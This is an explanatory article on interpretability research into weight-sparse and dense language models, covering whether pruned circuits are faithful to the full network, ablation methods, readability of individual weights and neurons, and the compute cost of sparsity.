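Most of these descriptions are tests on one token or its immediate neighbors. They don't explain how several connections together carry information from an opening quote mark to the end of a string. For the circuits that Gao and colleagues explained, a person worked out how the connections work together, starting from a known task and a pruned set of nodes.

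## Testing whether the reading is true of the network

A person can understand a circuit and still be wrong about the network it came from. A reading is faithful if it describes how the full network does the task, which is a separate question from whether constrained networks are easier to read. A low task loss in the pruned circuit cannot establish faithfulness, because pruning switches off most of the model and can keep any combination of parts that gives the right answer. The full model may reach that answer in another way.

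### Circuits that do the task differently from the model

In February 2026, Drori's *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* tested whether pruning finds a network's mechanisms or creates them. The sparse models had two layers and between 0.5 and 1.3 million nonzero weights. Their circuits were mostly smaller than a dense model's and looked interpretable. But earlier studies had made image networks with random weights perform well just by choosing which parts to keep, so pruning might have created the mechanisms in these circuits.

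One check used a nonsense task. In the ordinary pronoun task, the model reads a text such as "when leo ran to the beach," and should continue with "he". Drori changed the correct answers to "is" for male names and "when" for female ones. Training gave the model no reason to learn this rule, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave the assigned word a probability of more than 95%. The model does distinguish male from female names, so pruning probably reused that ability and found accidental paths from it to the two words. The real task needed only about 10 nodes for a similar loss, but a circuit of a few dozen nodes is not by itself evidence that the model works the way the circuit does.

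Another check compared attention patterns in the full and pruned models. In the full model, one head attends strongly from the last token to the name. In the pruned model, the same head attends equally to every token, because the circuit contains no query or key nodes. The circuit still works because its value nodes are active on names and nearly inactive on other tokens. Someone reading this circuit would miss that the head attends selectively to the name in the full model.

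Individual nodes also changed roles. One node responded to female names in the pruned model and to male names in the full model. Another distinguished questions from statements in the pruned model, but in the full model its activation at the end of a sentence did not predict whether the sentence was a question or a statement.

The most serious failure concerned prompts with two names, such as "when rita was at the house, alex hugged her". The pronoun should match the first name. In all the prompts used for pruning, the two names had opposite genders, so two different rules gave the right answer:

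| First name | Second name | Match the first name | Use the opposite of the second name |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rita | Alex | her | her |
| Rita | Mia | her | him |

The full model was right 89% of the time when the genders differed and 81% of the time when they were the same, so its pronoun must mostly match the first name. Drori pruned the model 100 times with different random starting points and data orders, and 77 runs reached the target loss of 0.15. Many of these 77 circuits had captured only the wrong rule and gave the correct pronoun almost no probability when both names had the same gender.

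The wrong rule may still play a small part in the full model, which would explain why accuracy drops from 89% to 81% when the two rules disagree. But a reader who mistook such a circuit for the whole mechanism would predict the opposite of what the model usually does in those cases.

Drori concludes that the pruning method is flawed and that the results are weak evidence about whether sparse training itself is promising. The results also don't refute the three circuits that Gao and colleagues examined by hand. The bracket circuit correctly predicted mistakes on new kinds of prompt, which the wrong-rule circuits fail to do. The 16-fold difference in circuit size is more open to doubt because it depends on automatic pruning.

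### How layer normalization makes up for missing nodes

A transformer applies layer normalization to its residual channels before a layer uses them, dividing every channel by a measure of their overall size so that only relative sizes matter afterward. Pruning removes many contributions and makes the channels smaller, and the normalization then enlarges what is left.

For example, suppose the final normalization always scales the vector of channel values to a length of 10, and the model must choose between two answers. The "push" is how strongly the channels favor the right answer.

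| | Push before | Length before | Push after | Probability of the right answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full model | 10 | 50 | 2 | 88% |
| Pruned model | 1 | 2 | 5 | 99% |
| Pruned model with the full model's scaling | 1 | 2 | 0.2 | 55% |

The pruned model keeps only a tenth of the full model's push but is more confident than the full model. It performs little better than chance when given the full model's scaling.

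Drori confirmed that the values entering the final normalization were smaller in the pruned models. One can prevent the compensation by saving the numbers the full model divides by and using them in the pruned model. With this change, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss. They did better on same-gender prompts in a model with 3,072 residual channels but worse in one with 1,024. Drori had tuned the pruning settings only once per model, so luck may explain the difference. Either way, fixing the normalization doesn't guarantee a faithful circuit.

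The vision study *Sparse but Not Simpler* uses a similar safeguard, in which each normalization divides by at least as much as in the full model. Without it, the circuits of heavily pruned models looked smaller than those of the dense model, which would have suggested that pruning simplifies a network. The study also trains each circuit to reproduce the model's own decisions, because training on the correct labels would reward a circuit for fixing the model's mistakes. It then trims the circuits until all agree equally well with their models. With these controls, the average class circuit took up 15.0% of the nodes in the dense model and 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points more in four pruned models.

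### What to put in place of a switched-off node

A circuit's apparent quality also depends on what ablation puts in place of the other nodes.

| Replacement | Advantage | Problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | Simple, and leaves nothing of the node behind | Removes constant values that later layers may need |
| The node's average | Keeps its constant contribution | May be a value that the node never takes |
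| Its value on another input (resampling) | Always a realistic value | Brings in information from that other input |
| The constant that gives the lowest loss | Disturbs the model as little as a constant can | Chosen to help the circuit succeed |

A node that outputs 10 on a tenth of all inputs and 0 on the rest has an average output of 1. Setting it to 1 gives the later layers a value they never receive from it in normal use.

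Drori switched from averages to zeros because zeros gave smaller circuits at the same loss, but later regretted the switch. Averages might have given more faithful circuits, though with about 100 nodes for the pronoun task. Another researcher commented under the post that zeros usually gave larger circuits in their own experiments, so the effect seems to depend on the setup. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) introduced the lowest-loss constant and obtained smaller circuits with lower loss than earlier methods. By Drori's argument, that improvement alone doesn't make the circuits more faithful.

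In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) surveyed such choices and found that seemingly insignificant changes in the ablation method strongly affect faithfulness scores. The choice of inputs matters too, because an average score can hide bad cases. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for the inputs on which three well-known circuits differed most from their full models. On those inputs, two of the three circuits failed to behave like the full model, including one for a task much like Drori's two-name prompts.

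### Switching off random or adversarial subsets

Ordinary pruning tests a circuit only with every node outside it off. This can hide nodes that matter but cancel each other out. Suppose four nodes add 2, 3, −3 and −1 to the difference between the right answer's score and the wrong one's. The full model's total is 1, which gives the right answer a probability of 73%. A circuit containing only the first node has a total of 2, which gives 88%, so the other three seem unnecessary. But if only the node that adds 3 is off, the total is −2 and the probability falls to 12%.

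In another comment under Drori's post, a researcher who works on splitting models' weights into simple pieces proposed a stricter test:

1. Choose the nodes to keep.
2. Switch off only some of the others. Pick them at random, or search for the subset that raises the loss the most.
3. Accept the circuit only if it still works.

The search has to use the same subset for a whole batch of prompts. Otherwise it could exploit random noise on each prompt and break a circuit even if it is faithful.

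In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) applied this test to a dense language model with 67 million parameters. They had split its weight matrices into about 10,000 active pieces, each of which reads one pattern from a layer's input and writes one pattern to its output. Their circuits consist of these pieces instead of neurons. After "The princess lost", the full model gives "her" a probability of 0.586.

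| How they found the circuit | Pieces | Probability with all other pieces off | Probability with the worst subset off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Switching off all other pieces | 6 | 0.895 | below 0.0005 |
| Switching off random and adversarial subsets | 150 | 1.000 | 0.443 |

The six-piece circuit explains only part of what the model does, because it leaves out the pieces that hold back other predictions. It still looks convincing. One part carries the information that a princess is female to the next word, while another detects the verb and predicts a pronoun, and the circuit even works for "The lady lost her crown". Random subsets alone did not correct the omission, and produced a 14-piece circuit that failed the adversarial test just as badly.

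A second example shows how ordinary pruning can hide a necessary step. The model had to close an angle bracket. Removing the relevant attention pieces in layer 1 of the full model reduced the probability of the right answer from 0.547 to 0.015, but removing the same pieces from the pruned circuit, with the rest of the model turned off, left the probability near 1.

It is unclear how strict the test should be, because a longer search finds worse subsets, and some of them may exploit noise in parts that hardly matter. Bushnaq and colleagues have no fully satisfying answer, but they suggest that a circuit should withstand the ablations people are likely to perform in practice. Their own pieces hold up moderately well against a 20-step search but not at all against a 160-step one.

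For weight-sparse models, Drori proposes finding a good measure of faithfulness, changing the pruning method to satisfy it, and then checking whether sparse models still have smaller circuits. The outcome is hard to predict. If the stricter test enlarges all circuits by the same factor, the 16-fold advantage will stay the same, but dense models may well have more canceling parts, in which case their circuits would grow more and the advantage would increase.

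### Are the parts easier to read?

Researchers asked whether sparsity makes a network's parts more readable well before anyone trained weight-sparse language models. In 2019, Frankle and Bau's *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks* considered whether removing unnecessary weights would expose a simpler function, force concepts to share units, or make no difference. They compared the image regions where each unit was most active with regions people had labeled with colors, textures, objects and scenes. They counted a unit as interpretable if the overlap between its regions and those for one concept exceeded 5% of their combined area.

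In each round, they removed 20% of the remaining weights and retrained the network from an early point in its training. Pruning did not change the number of interpretable units until accuracy fell. With 89% of the weights removed, nearly 80% of the originally interpretable units were still interpretable, and about 70% of those still recognized the same concept. But this measure covers only what a unit responds to, and having fewer connections could still make it easier to find out why the unit responds to it.

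Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim study individual weights by removing a single weight from an otherwise intact model, so their results don't depend on pruning. To describe a weight, their program shows a language model the positions in a text that account for 90% of the weight's effect on the predictions, with eight tokens of context on each side. The language model writes 100 candidate descriptions, each a short Python function that checks whether a position meets some condition, such as whether the token is `import` or `from`. The program then keeps the candidate with the highest score.

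The score depends on where the weight's effect occurs. Let L be the normal loss and D the increase in loss when the weight is off everywhere. Then

- recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight on only at "yes" positions − L)/D
- inverse = 1 − (loss with the weight on only at "no" positions − L)/D
- score = the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse

For example, suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010. If the increase is 0.0001 when the weight stays on only at the "yes" positions, recovery is 0.9. If it is 0.0008 when the weight stays on only at the "no" positions, inverse is 0.2. The score is 0.8, which is above the pass mark of 0.75. A function that always answers yes would score 1, so the program rejects any description that covers more than half of the positions. A function that answers yes at a random half of the positions scores about 0.5.

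The best of 100 candidates can fit one text by chance, so Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim rescored each description on ten new stretches of text. They counted a weight only if its description's average score was reliably high. The table gives the percentage of sampled nonzero weights that passed.

| Model | Original text | One new text | Ten new texts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sparse, Python code (Gao and colleagues) | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
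| Sparse, short stories (Drori) | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Dense, short stories (Drori) | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

An earlier summary of the study, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives 17–35% for the sparse models and 5–9% for the dense ones, which matches the results on one new text. The stricter test lowers every rate but widens the gap between sparse and dense models. For the two models trained on short stories, the sparse model's rate goes from 1.6 times the dense model's to 6.4 times. Using a different language model to write the descriptions changed the rates by up to 30 percentage points but did not change the ranking of the four models.

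Part of the gap may arise because a typical weight in a dense model has too small an effect to measure well, but this can't explain all of it. Among weights with large effects, 20–30% passed in the sparse models and at most 3% in the dense ones. Dense models may still be readable despite these low rates, because a single weight may be the wrong unit for them. Bushnaq and colleagues found that the pieces of their dense model tend to respond to coherent categories of input.

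#### What "when a weight matters" leaves out

A description in the study doesn't explain what the weight computes or how it works with other weights. A weight that matters at `import` could make a module name more likely, make something else less likely, or cancel another weight. Since the descriptions only test nearby tokens, they also can't express "this word refers to a person" or "this position is inside an open string". Weights with such roles fail the test even if their meaning is simple, so in this respect the rates are lower limits.

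The descriptions can add to what a neuron's activations reveal. For example, one neuron in the sparse story model appears from its activations to detect verbs of speech such as "whispered". Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim examined the 20 most influential of its 86 input weights. Six respond to verbs of speech and raise the neuron's activation, three respond to verbs such as "thought" and lower it, and seven respond to punctuation. However, this grouping includes weights whose descriptions failed. The one said to respond to "would" and "could" scored only 0.27, and it was included because it resembles its neighbors.

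The study also calls the weights that are exactly zero "trivially interpretable" and concludes that most of a sparse model's parameters have an explanation. A network whose weights were all zero would count as perfectly interpretable by that standard, so the rates for nonzero weights are more informative.

### When do two networks share a circuit?

Even a faithful circuit can lead to false conclusions when people compare networks. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, studied this with simple proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. The model receives some assumptions and a goal, and must write the next proof step. Four of the nine tasks need one rule, such as proving "p and q" from p and q, and the other five combine rules. The names are random, so the model can't simply memorize the answers.

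They trained transformers with about 416 million weights at five levels of sparsity, first on worked examples and then with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. Accuracy in percent, averaged over three training runs and two test sets, was:

| Weights at zero | After training on examples | After reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (dense) | 59.3 | 93.7 |
| 25% | 66.6 | 93.7 |
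| 50% | 67.3 | 99.0 |
| 75% | 69.9 | 96.6 |
| 90% | 74.2 | 98.3 |

Sparsity did not hurt performance on these narrow tasks, but none of the models is nearly as sparse as Gao and colleagues' sparsest models. When the dense and 75% sparse models were tested on problems that had a different format or needed deeper proofs, their average accuracy fell from 95.8% to between 0.4% and 2.9%. Circuits from these models therefore describe how the models handle one format, not how they reason about proofs in general.

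To compare circuits, Sheng and Fu list the ten most important parts of each and divide the number of parts on both lists by the number on at least one. Two lists with eight parts in common have an overlap of 8/12, or 0.67. For the dense and 75% sparse models, the result depended heavily on what they compared:

| Parts compared | Overlap | Overlap expected by chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attention heads, with ties broken by position in the model | 0.666 | 0.199 |
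| Attention heads, with ties broken at random | 0.028 | – |
| Groups of connections | 0.163 | 0.126 or 0.155 |
| Attention heads, ranked by another method without ties | 0.006 | 0.005 |
| Single weights, ranked by the same method | 0 | 0 |

The overlap of 0.666 is weak evidence that the models share most of their mechanism, because many of the 1,024 heads had equal scores. For both models, the program broke these ties by taking the heads that came first, which put the same heads on both lists. A significance test did not reveal the problem because its random lists did not have this bias.

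For groups of connections, the conclusion depends on how chance is defined. If every group is equally likely to appear on the list, the expected overlap is 0.126, and the observed overlap of 0.163 is barely significant at the usual 5% level. If groups with high scores are more likely to appear, the expected overlap is 0.155, and there is no evidence of a shared circuit.

The choice of what to extract can also reverse a comparison of circuit sizes. Sheng and Fu compared models trained on single rules, combined rules, or single rules followed by combined ones before reinforcement learning. The models trained on both in sequence had the smallest circuits when the extraction kept a compact core that preserved the right answer. They had the largest circuits when the extraction kept more types of node and targeted a loss of at most 0.04, although only about 30% of those searches met the target.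 With looser limits, their circuits were between the other two groups' in size.

A claim about a circuit is stronger if removing specific nodes has a specific effect. In the 75% sparse model, Sheng and Fu switched off the nodes in each combined task's circuit that were not in the circuits for the separate rules. Accuracy on the combined tasks fell from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, while accuracy on the separate rules stayed above 99%. In the dense model, removing 53,950 such nodes from one task's extracted circuit left accuracy on that task unchanged at 53.5%.

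Sheng and Fu recommend that researchers report which type of circuit they extracted, the rule and loss limit they used, how they broke ties, and what overlap they would expect by chance.

### A checklist for circuit claims

| Check | What to do | Warning sign |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nonsense task | Prune the same model for arbitrary answers that it never learned to give | The nonsense circuit is about as small as the real one |
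| Inputs outside the pruning set | Use prompts on which rival rules give different answers | The circuit and the full model disagree |
| Repeated seeds | Prune many times from different random starting points, and break ties at random | Circuits with the same loss behave differently on new prompts |
| Activations before and after pruning | Compare each node and attention pattern in the full and pruned models, with the same normalization scale | A node responds to something else after pruning |
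| Partial ablation | Switch off random and adversarial subsets of the nodes outside the circuit | The circuit stops working |
| Dense baseline of equal loss | Prune a dense model with the same general loss, using the same method and search effort, and count nodes as well as edges | The sparse model's advantage shrinks or disappears |

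## What readability costs in accuracy and compute

A constraint that makes a network easier to read can also make it less accurate, slower to train or more compute-intensive to run. These drawbacks are often minor for small rule-based classifiers but major for weight-sparse language models, where the main drawback is the extra computation.

### Loss against circuit size

Gao and colleagues compared models by their loss on Python code and by the average size of their circuits for the 20 tasks. They varied both the total number of weights, including zeros, and L0, the number of weights that may be nonzero.

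| Change | Loss | Circuits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fewer nonzero weights, same total | Rises | Shrink |
| More total weights, same L0 | Falls | Shrink |

The capability-interpretability frontier consists of the best combinations of loss and circuit size. On this frontier, a model of a given total size can have smaller circuits only if its loss is higher. Widening the model moves the whole frontier, so loss and circuit size can both decrease.

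Width helps because a wide model can do whatever a narrow one can by leaving its extra neurons unconnected. The same number of connections is also spread over more neurons, so each neuron has fewer. The choice of which weights are nonzero also carries information, so a larger model can express much more with the same number of connections. Gao and colleagues estimate this information as roughly L0 · log N bits, where L0 is the number of nonzero weights and N is the total number of weights. For a million nonzero weights, an exact count gives about 4.7 bits per nonzero weight in a model with 10 million total weights, and 11.4 bits in a model with a billion.

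Readability depends on more than circuit size. A neuron would be easier to describe if it were simply on or off, so Gao and colleagues tested how well circuits work when every node can take only two values. For each node, they tried thresholds a quarter, half and three quarters of the way between its lowest and highest activation. They used the average activation on each side of the threshold as the two starting values, then gradually turned the node into a step function. Wider models with the same number of nonzero weights (L0) tended to tolerate this better, although the results were noisy. For a fixed total size, models with more nonzero weights tolerated it better, the opposite of the result for circuit size. One possible reason is that a model with few connections has to encode more information in the strength of each signal, as the bracket circuit does when it uses one channel to distinguish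 three nesting depths.

Widening models has not yet made the method work at large scale. Gao and colleagues report that preserving interpretability beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remains a challenge. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, repeats this limit a year later. Some later models have more nonzero weights than the 14.8 million in the largest model of the original comparison, but they are much less sparse. For example, Sheng and Fu's theorem-proving models have about 416 million weights, so the version with 90% zeros would have about 42 million nonzero weights, or one in ten, if the constraint covers all of them. In the sparsest models of Gao and colleagues, one weight in a thousand is nonzero.

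### Why zeros save so little time

A weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense model of comparable capability, both to train and to run. Its zero weights don't save work on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that train and run most neural networks, because GPUs get their speed from processing large blocks of numbers at once, whether or not the numbers are zero.

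An H100, a GPU common in AI data centers, can do about 989 trillion operations per second on its Tensor Cores, the circuits that multiply blocks of numbers. The rest of the chip can do about 60 trillion. Tensor Core instructions handle blocks of up to 128 by 256 numbers. If one weight in a thousand is nonzero and the nonzero weights are scattered at random, a block of that size contains about 33 nonzero weights. Almost no block is empty, so the chip can skip almost none of them, and nearly all its multiplications are by zero.

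The alternative is to process only the nonzero weights on the slower circuits, which are about 16 times slower. In the ideal case, this is faster overall when fewer than one weight in 16 is nonzero. In practice, Gao and colleagues found it faster only when fewer than 1% were nonzero, because scattered weights force the chip to fetch numbers individually and prevent it from reusing data it has already loaded.

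Newer GPUs can also skip some zeros on their Tensor Cores if every group of four neighboring weights contains at least two zeros. This can at most double the speed, and Gao and colleagues usually measured a smaller gain. The speedup is about the same whether 50% or 99% of a model's weights are zero.

Training has a further bottleneck. Each weight matrix takes part in three large multiplications per update:

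- computing the layer's output
- passing the gradient back to the layer's inputs
- computing the gradient for the weights

Training a layer requires three matrix multiplications, which compute its output, the gradient for its inputs and the gradient for its weights. Sparse weights can speed up the first two, but the third multiplies two dense matrices. Even if the first two took no time, training would be only about three times as fast. To avoid computing the whole weight gradient, Gao and colleagues suggest estimating which weights will survive the projection, or choosing them only once every many steps. The top-k operation also took significant time because the standard program sorts the values. Searching for the cutoff by repeatedly halving the range was much faster.

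Gao and colleagues consider these training problems solvable, but not the underlying disadvantage. A chip built for scattered weights would need wiring that could send any weight to any arithmetic unit, and this wiring takes up space that a dense chip uses for arithmetic. They conclude that their kind of sparse network will probably never be as efficient as a dense one, and that they will probably never train a frontier model this way. Their goal is a fully interpretable model about as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model from 2020. At the current ratio, such a model would take 100 to 1,000 times the computation of a dense equivalent.

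### Does readability have to cost accuracy?

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin calls the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth. When the data are structured and the inputs are meaningful, such as a person's age or number of previous arrests, complex and simple classifiers often perform about equally well. For example, some American courts use a proprietary score called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. A short list of rules based on age, sex and previous offenses predicts this about as accurately.

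Rudin also gives a reason to expect such results. For many datasets, a large number of different models fit about equally well. The larger and more varied this group is, the more likely it is to contain a readable model. Readability can even improve accuracy, because people who understand a model can spot and correct errors in the data.

The rule networks partly support Rudin's claim. The Rule-based Representation Learner was about as accurate as XGBoost, but its final layer is harder to read. DR-Net's rules are simpler, but it was slightly less accurate than an ordinary network. For Concept Rule Sets, shortening the rules lowered accuracy almost not at all on Connect-4 but a lot on letter recognition. So Rudin's claim holds well when a few inputs nearly determine the answer, as with the odor of a mushroom, and less well when the answer depends on many inputs that each provide little information.

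Language is closer to the second situation. A single token means little without its context, so a model has to build meaningful features before any simple rule can use them. It also has to predict thousands of different tokens, which requires many facts about words and the world. No short list of rules can hold all these facts, although each rule could still be readable by itself.

Rudin's argument about large groups of equally good models may still apply, but it only makes it likely that a readable model exists. Training also has to find that model with a practical amount of compute. Gao and colleagues measured the frontier for one training method, so a better method could improve it. But they concede that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description. They also suspect that a little superposition, spread over groups of a few nodes, may be inherently useful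 to a model.

The trade-off can disappear when a model has more capacity than its task needs. Sheng and Fu's sparse models did at least as well as their dense ones on narrow proof tasks. General text prediction is different because there is nearly always more to learn, and every connection the constraint removes could have helped the model learn some of it.

### Bridges from a sparse model to a dense one

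Even if sparse models take too much compute to use, they might still help explain dense ones. Gao and colleagues tried this by training a sparse model next to an existing dense model and connecting the two with bridges, one before each attention or MLP layer. Each bridge has an encoder that maps the dense model's residual channels to the sparse model's, and a decoder that maps them back.

The sparse model has to predict text as usual, but it also has to work in parallel with the dense one. Let dᵢ and sᵢ be the residual channels of the dense and sparse models before sublayer i, let fᵢ be the encoder and gᵢ the decoder, and let y be the dense model's prediction. Denseᵢ and Sparseᵢ stand for running the rest of each model from that sublayer on. Three terms, each summed over the sublayers, join the ordinary loss:

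- **Translation:** NMSE(fᵢ(dᵢ), sᵢ) + NMSE(gᵢ(sᵢ), dᵢ)
- **Dense to sparse:** KL(y, Sparseᵢ(fᵢ(dᵢ)))
- **Sparse to dense:** KL(y, Denseᵢ(gᵢ(sᵢ)))

NMSE is the squared error relative to the size of the target, and KL measures how far one set of predicted probabilities is from another. The translation term alone would allow the two models to hold the same information but use it differently. The KL terms discourage this by comparing the dense model's prediction with the prediction made by running one model up to some point and the other from there. A model with eight sublayers allows 2⁸ = 256 mixtures of dense and sparse sublayers. Training covers only the mixtures that switch between models once, which approximates covering all of them but takes less compute.

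In each of two tests on a four-layer dense model, Gao and colleagues picked a channel in a sparse circuit that seemed to represent a known property of the code. They measured how its activation differed between two prompts, translated that difference through the bridge, and added the result to the dense model's activations at strengths from 0 to 1.

- **Quote marks.** The channel distinguishes single from double quotes. The prompt contained a double-quoted string, and the change pushed the channel toward its value for a single-quoted one. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quote rose steeply.
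- **Colons.** In a second sparse model with bridges to the same dense model, a channel is strongly negative throughout lines that begin with `if`, `while` or `except`, all of which should end in a colon. The prompt ended in `return True`, and the change pushed the channel toward its value for `while True`. The dense model became more likely to write a colon, but less steeply than in the quotation test.

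These results show that a channel found in the sparse model corresponds to something the dense model uses. They don't show that the dense model computes it in the same way, since two different circuits could produce the same signal. Largely the same tokens are hard for sparse and dense models to predict, and the correlation is about as strong as between two dense models with different random starting points. This is some evidence that the models compute in similar ways, but it is indirect, because tokens can be hard to predict for reasons unrelated to a model's internal workings.

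Bridges let people keep using the efficient dense model and consult the sparse one only for explanations, but training the sparse model still takes compute. Gao and colleagues propose to save more compute by training the sparse model on a narrow set of important behaviors, such as deception or the refusal of harmful requests. The sparse model would then explain only those behaviors.

### Sparse factors for a trained model

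Rewriting the weights of a trained model takes less compute than training a sparse one. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) replace a dense weight matrix W with the product of two sparse matrices, A and B. This adds a layer of units between the inputs and outputs, and each unit reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs.

Two sparse matrices can stand in for a dense one when the dense one contains repeated patterns. Suppose 100 inputs all affect 100 outputs with a weight of 1. The original matrix needs 10,000 weights for this, while a single unit that adds up the inputs and passes the sum to every output needs only 200. Real matrices are less regular, so the product is an approximation. For typical inputs h, the method looks for the factors that

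minimize the average of ‖hW − hAB‖², with at most K nonzero weights in A and B together

The method improves one factor while holding the other fixed, then swaps them. To improve a factor, it alternates between a least-squares fit and a projection that keeps only the largest entries. This projection is the top-k zeroing used in weight-sparse training, applied to a copy of the trained weights. The method can take much less compute than weight-sparse training because it only has to approximate a known matrix, not learn to model language.

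Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 Small in this way and compared the result with a model trained under a sparsity constraint from the start. Both models have about 26.8 million nonzero weights in these layers.

| Model | Tokens used | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sparse factors | 4.2 million | 3.90 |
| Sparse factors after fine-tuning | 20.6 million | 3.44 |
| Sparse training from the start | 2,884 million | 3.45 |

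The errors of the individual matrices add up, which is why the first version does so much worse. Fine-tuning adjusts the nonzero weights without adding connections. The final model matches the loss of sparse training with 0.7% as many tokens, although this count leaves out the text that OpenAI used to train GPT-2. The method therefore saves tokens for someone who already has a trained model, but it doesn't reduce the compute needed for sparse training itself.

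On two of four tasks, the circuits in the two models needed similar numbers of connections. On the other two, switching off the circuits found in the sparsely trained model hardly affected its performance, while the circuit-finding method worked on all four tasks for the factored model. However, only about 68% of the sparsely trained model's weights were zero, and its activations were not sparse, so the comparison doesn't show that factoring can match the readability of a model with 99.9% zeros.

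Yan and colleagues also replaced single matrices in larger models, up to Qwen3.5-27B (27 billion parameters). The circuits again needed fewer connections than those from methods that train a substitute for the layer. The factoring step can therefore handle large matrices, but this doesn't show that the whole model can be made readable, because everything outside the one replaced matrix stayed dense.

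The meanings of the new units are also less certain than their connection counts. In a circuit for comparing numbers, four of six prominent units seemed to respond to numbers, quantities or measurements, and the other two to syntax or names. Yan and colleagues warn against assuming that every unit has a single meaning or acts independently. Fine-tuning adds further doubt, because the fine-tuned factors belong to a slightly different model from the original.

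### Restricting active neurons instead of weights

Another option is to leave the weights dense and limit how many neurons can be active at once. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, did this in five-layer models trained on short children's stories. Each MLP layer computes

output = V_out · TopK(ReLU(V_in · x))

where V_in and V_out are ordinary dense matrices and TopK keeps the K most active neurons for each token. Their main model has 8,192 neurons per layer, 32 times its 256 residual channels, and only eight of them may be active. The idea is that a neuron can afford to specialize if there are many neurons and each is rarely needed.

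A language model, GPT-4o-mini, tested how readable the neurons were. It described 100 random neurons based on the texts that activated them most, then used each description to judge whether the neuron would be active in each of 20 new examples, half of which activated it. The readability score is the share of correct judgments, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Model | Width (neurons per residual channel) | Score |
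| --- | --- | --- |
| Eight active neurons | 32 | 0.866 |
| Dense, same loss | 4 | 0.605 |
| Dense, same width | 32 | 0.667 |

Korznikov and colleagues report a 43% gain over the dense model with the same loss. The relative gain is larger when scores are measured from chance, at 0.366 compared with 0.105 for the dense model. The third model's results show that width alone explains little of the difference.

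They trained 35 models with different widths M (neurons per residual channel) and different limits K, and fitted a formula for the loss:

loss = 1.696 / (M^0.038 · K^0.015)

According to this formula, reducing K from 64 to 8 requires a model about (64/8)^(0.015/0.038) ≈ 2.3 times as wide to keep the same loss. The researchers take this as a sign that very sparse models need not predict text less well. However, this compares two sparse models. The main model is eight times as wide as the dense model with the same loss, so going from dense to sparse requires closer to an eightfold increase in width.

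The formula is also not very precise. It predicts a loss of 1.44 for the main model, but the measured loss was 1.466. That error is more than half of the 0.044 rise in loss that the formula predicts when K falls from 64 to 8 at this width.

The main model's MLP layers are eight times as wide as those of the dense model with the same loss, but they need only about four times as many multiplications if the program skips the inactive neurons. The model must calculate every neuron's activation to find the eight largest, but it can then ignore the output weights of the rest. This increase is far smaller than the 100-fold to 1,000-fold increase in computation for sparse weights. But the two figures come from different kinds of model, and the stories are much simpler than general text.

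The method also gives a different kind of readability, in which it is easier to see which neurons matter for a prompt than to trace how they affect one another. For 14 of 15 test prompts, a circuit of at most 50 neurons reproduced at least 95% of the model's probability for the right word, and the median circuit had 12 neurons. In one circuit, neurons for hunger and for "looking for something to" lead to the word "eat". Each circuit covers a single prompt, whereas Gao and colleagues look for one that handles every prompt of a type. Because the weights are dense, each neuron still has 256 input and 256 output weights.

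### Are dense networks readable already?

All these methods are based on the assumption that an ordinary network is too tangled to read. In late 2026, several groups questioned that assumption. Cammarata argues that the best-known evidence of tangled neurons came from flaws in an early image model, InceptionV1, and from weak tools. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100% were after changes to the architecture that help deep layers learn, with the same size and data. If this holds more generally, better training and better readability can go together.

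According to Cammarata, most neurons that still seem to have several jobs grew by association. One neuron began by detecting "iy", grew to detect "diy", and finally responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would think the neuron had two unrelated jobs. Roughly 10% of neurons in Qwen3-32B don't have one main job. Cammarata estimates that most of these have two related jobs, and that 2 to 4% of all neurons remain unexplained. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on whether weak activations count.

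Others have tested parts of this idea more formally. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary MLP neurons describe a model's activity as sparsely as sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to pull concepts apart. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to write descriptions of neurons in a model with 35 billion parameters. Given a description, another model could distinguish passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. Replacing a neuron's strong activations with values simulated from its description undid some of the damage caused by switching the neuron off, amounting to 73% of what any simulation could have undone.

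This makes the score of 0.605 for dense neurons in the children's-story model look less conclusive. The tests differ, and random text is easy to tell apart from the topic a neuron responds to most. But agents that run experiments also find patterns that a small language model misses when it only reads examples. Part of the apparent gap between sparse and dense models could therefore come from the tools used to interpret them. A fair comparison would apply the best available tools to both.

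Shone and Dunlap add that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. They also report that many neurons usually have to be changed before a model gets a fact wrong, but these neurons generally represent related concepts, so the fact is still readable even though it is spread across them. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that ordinary neurons steered a model's behavior about as well as trained methods and helped an auditor find hidden behaviors, but usually detected harmful text less well than trained classifiers.

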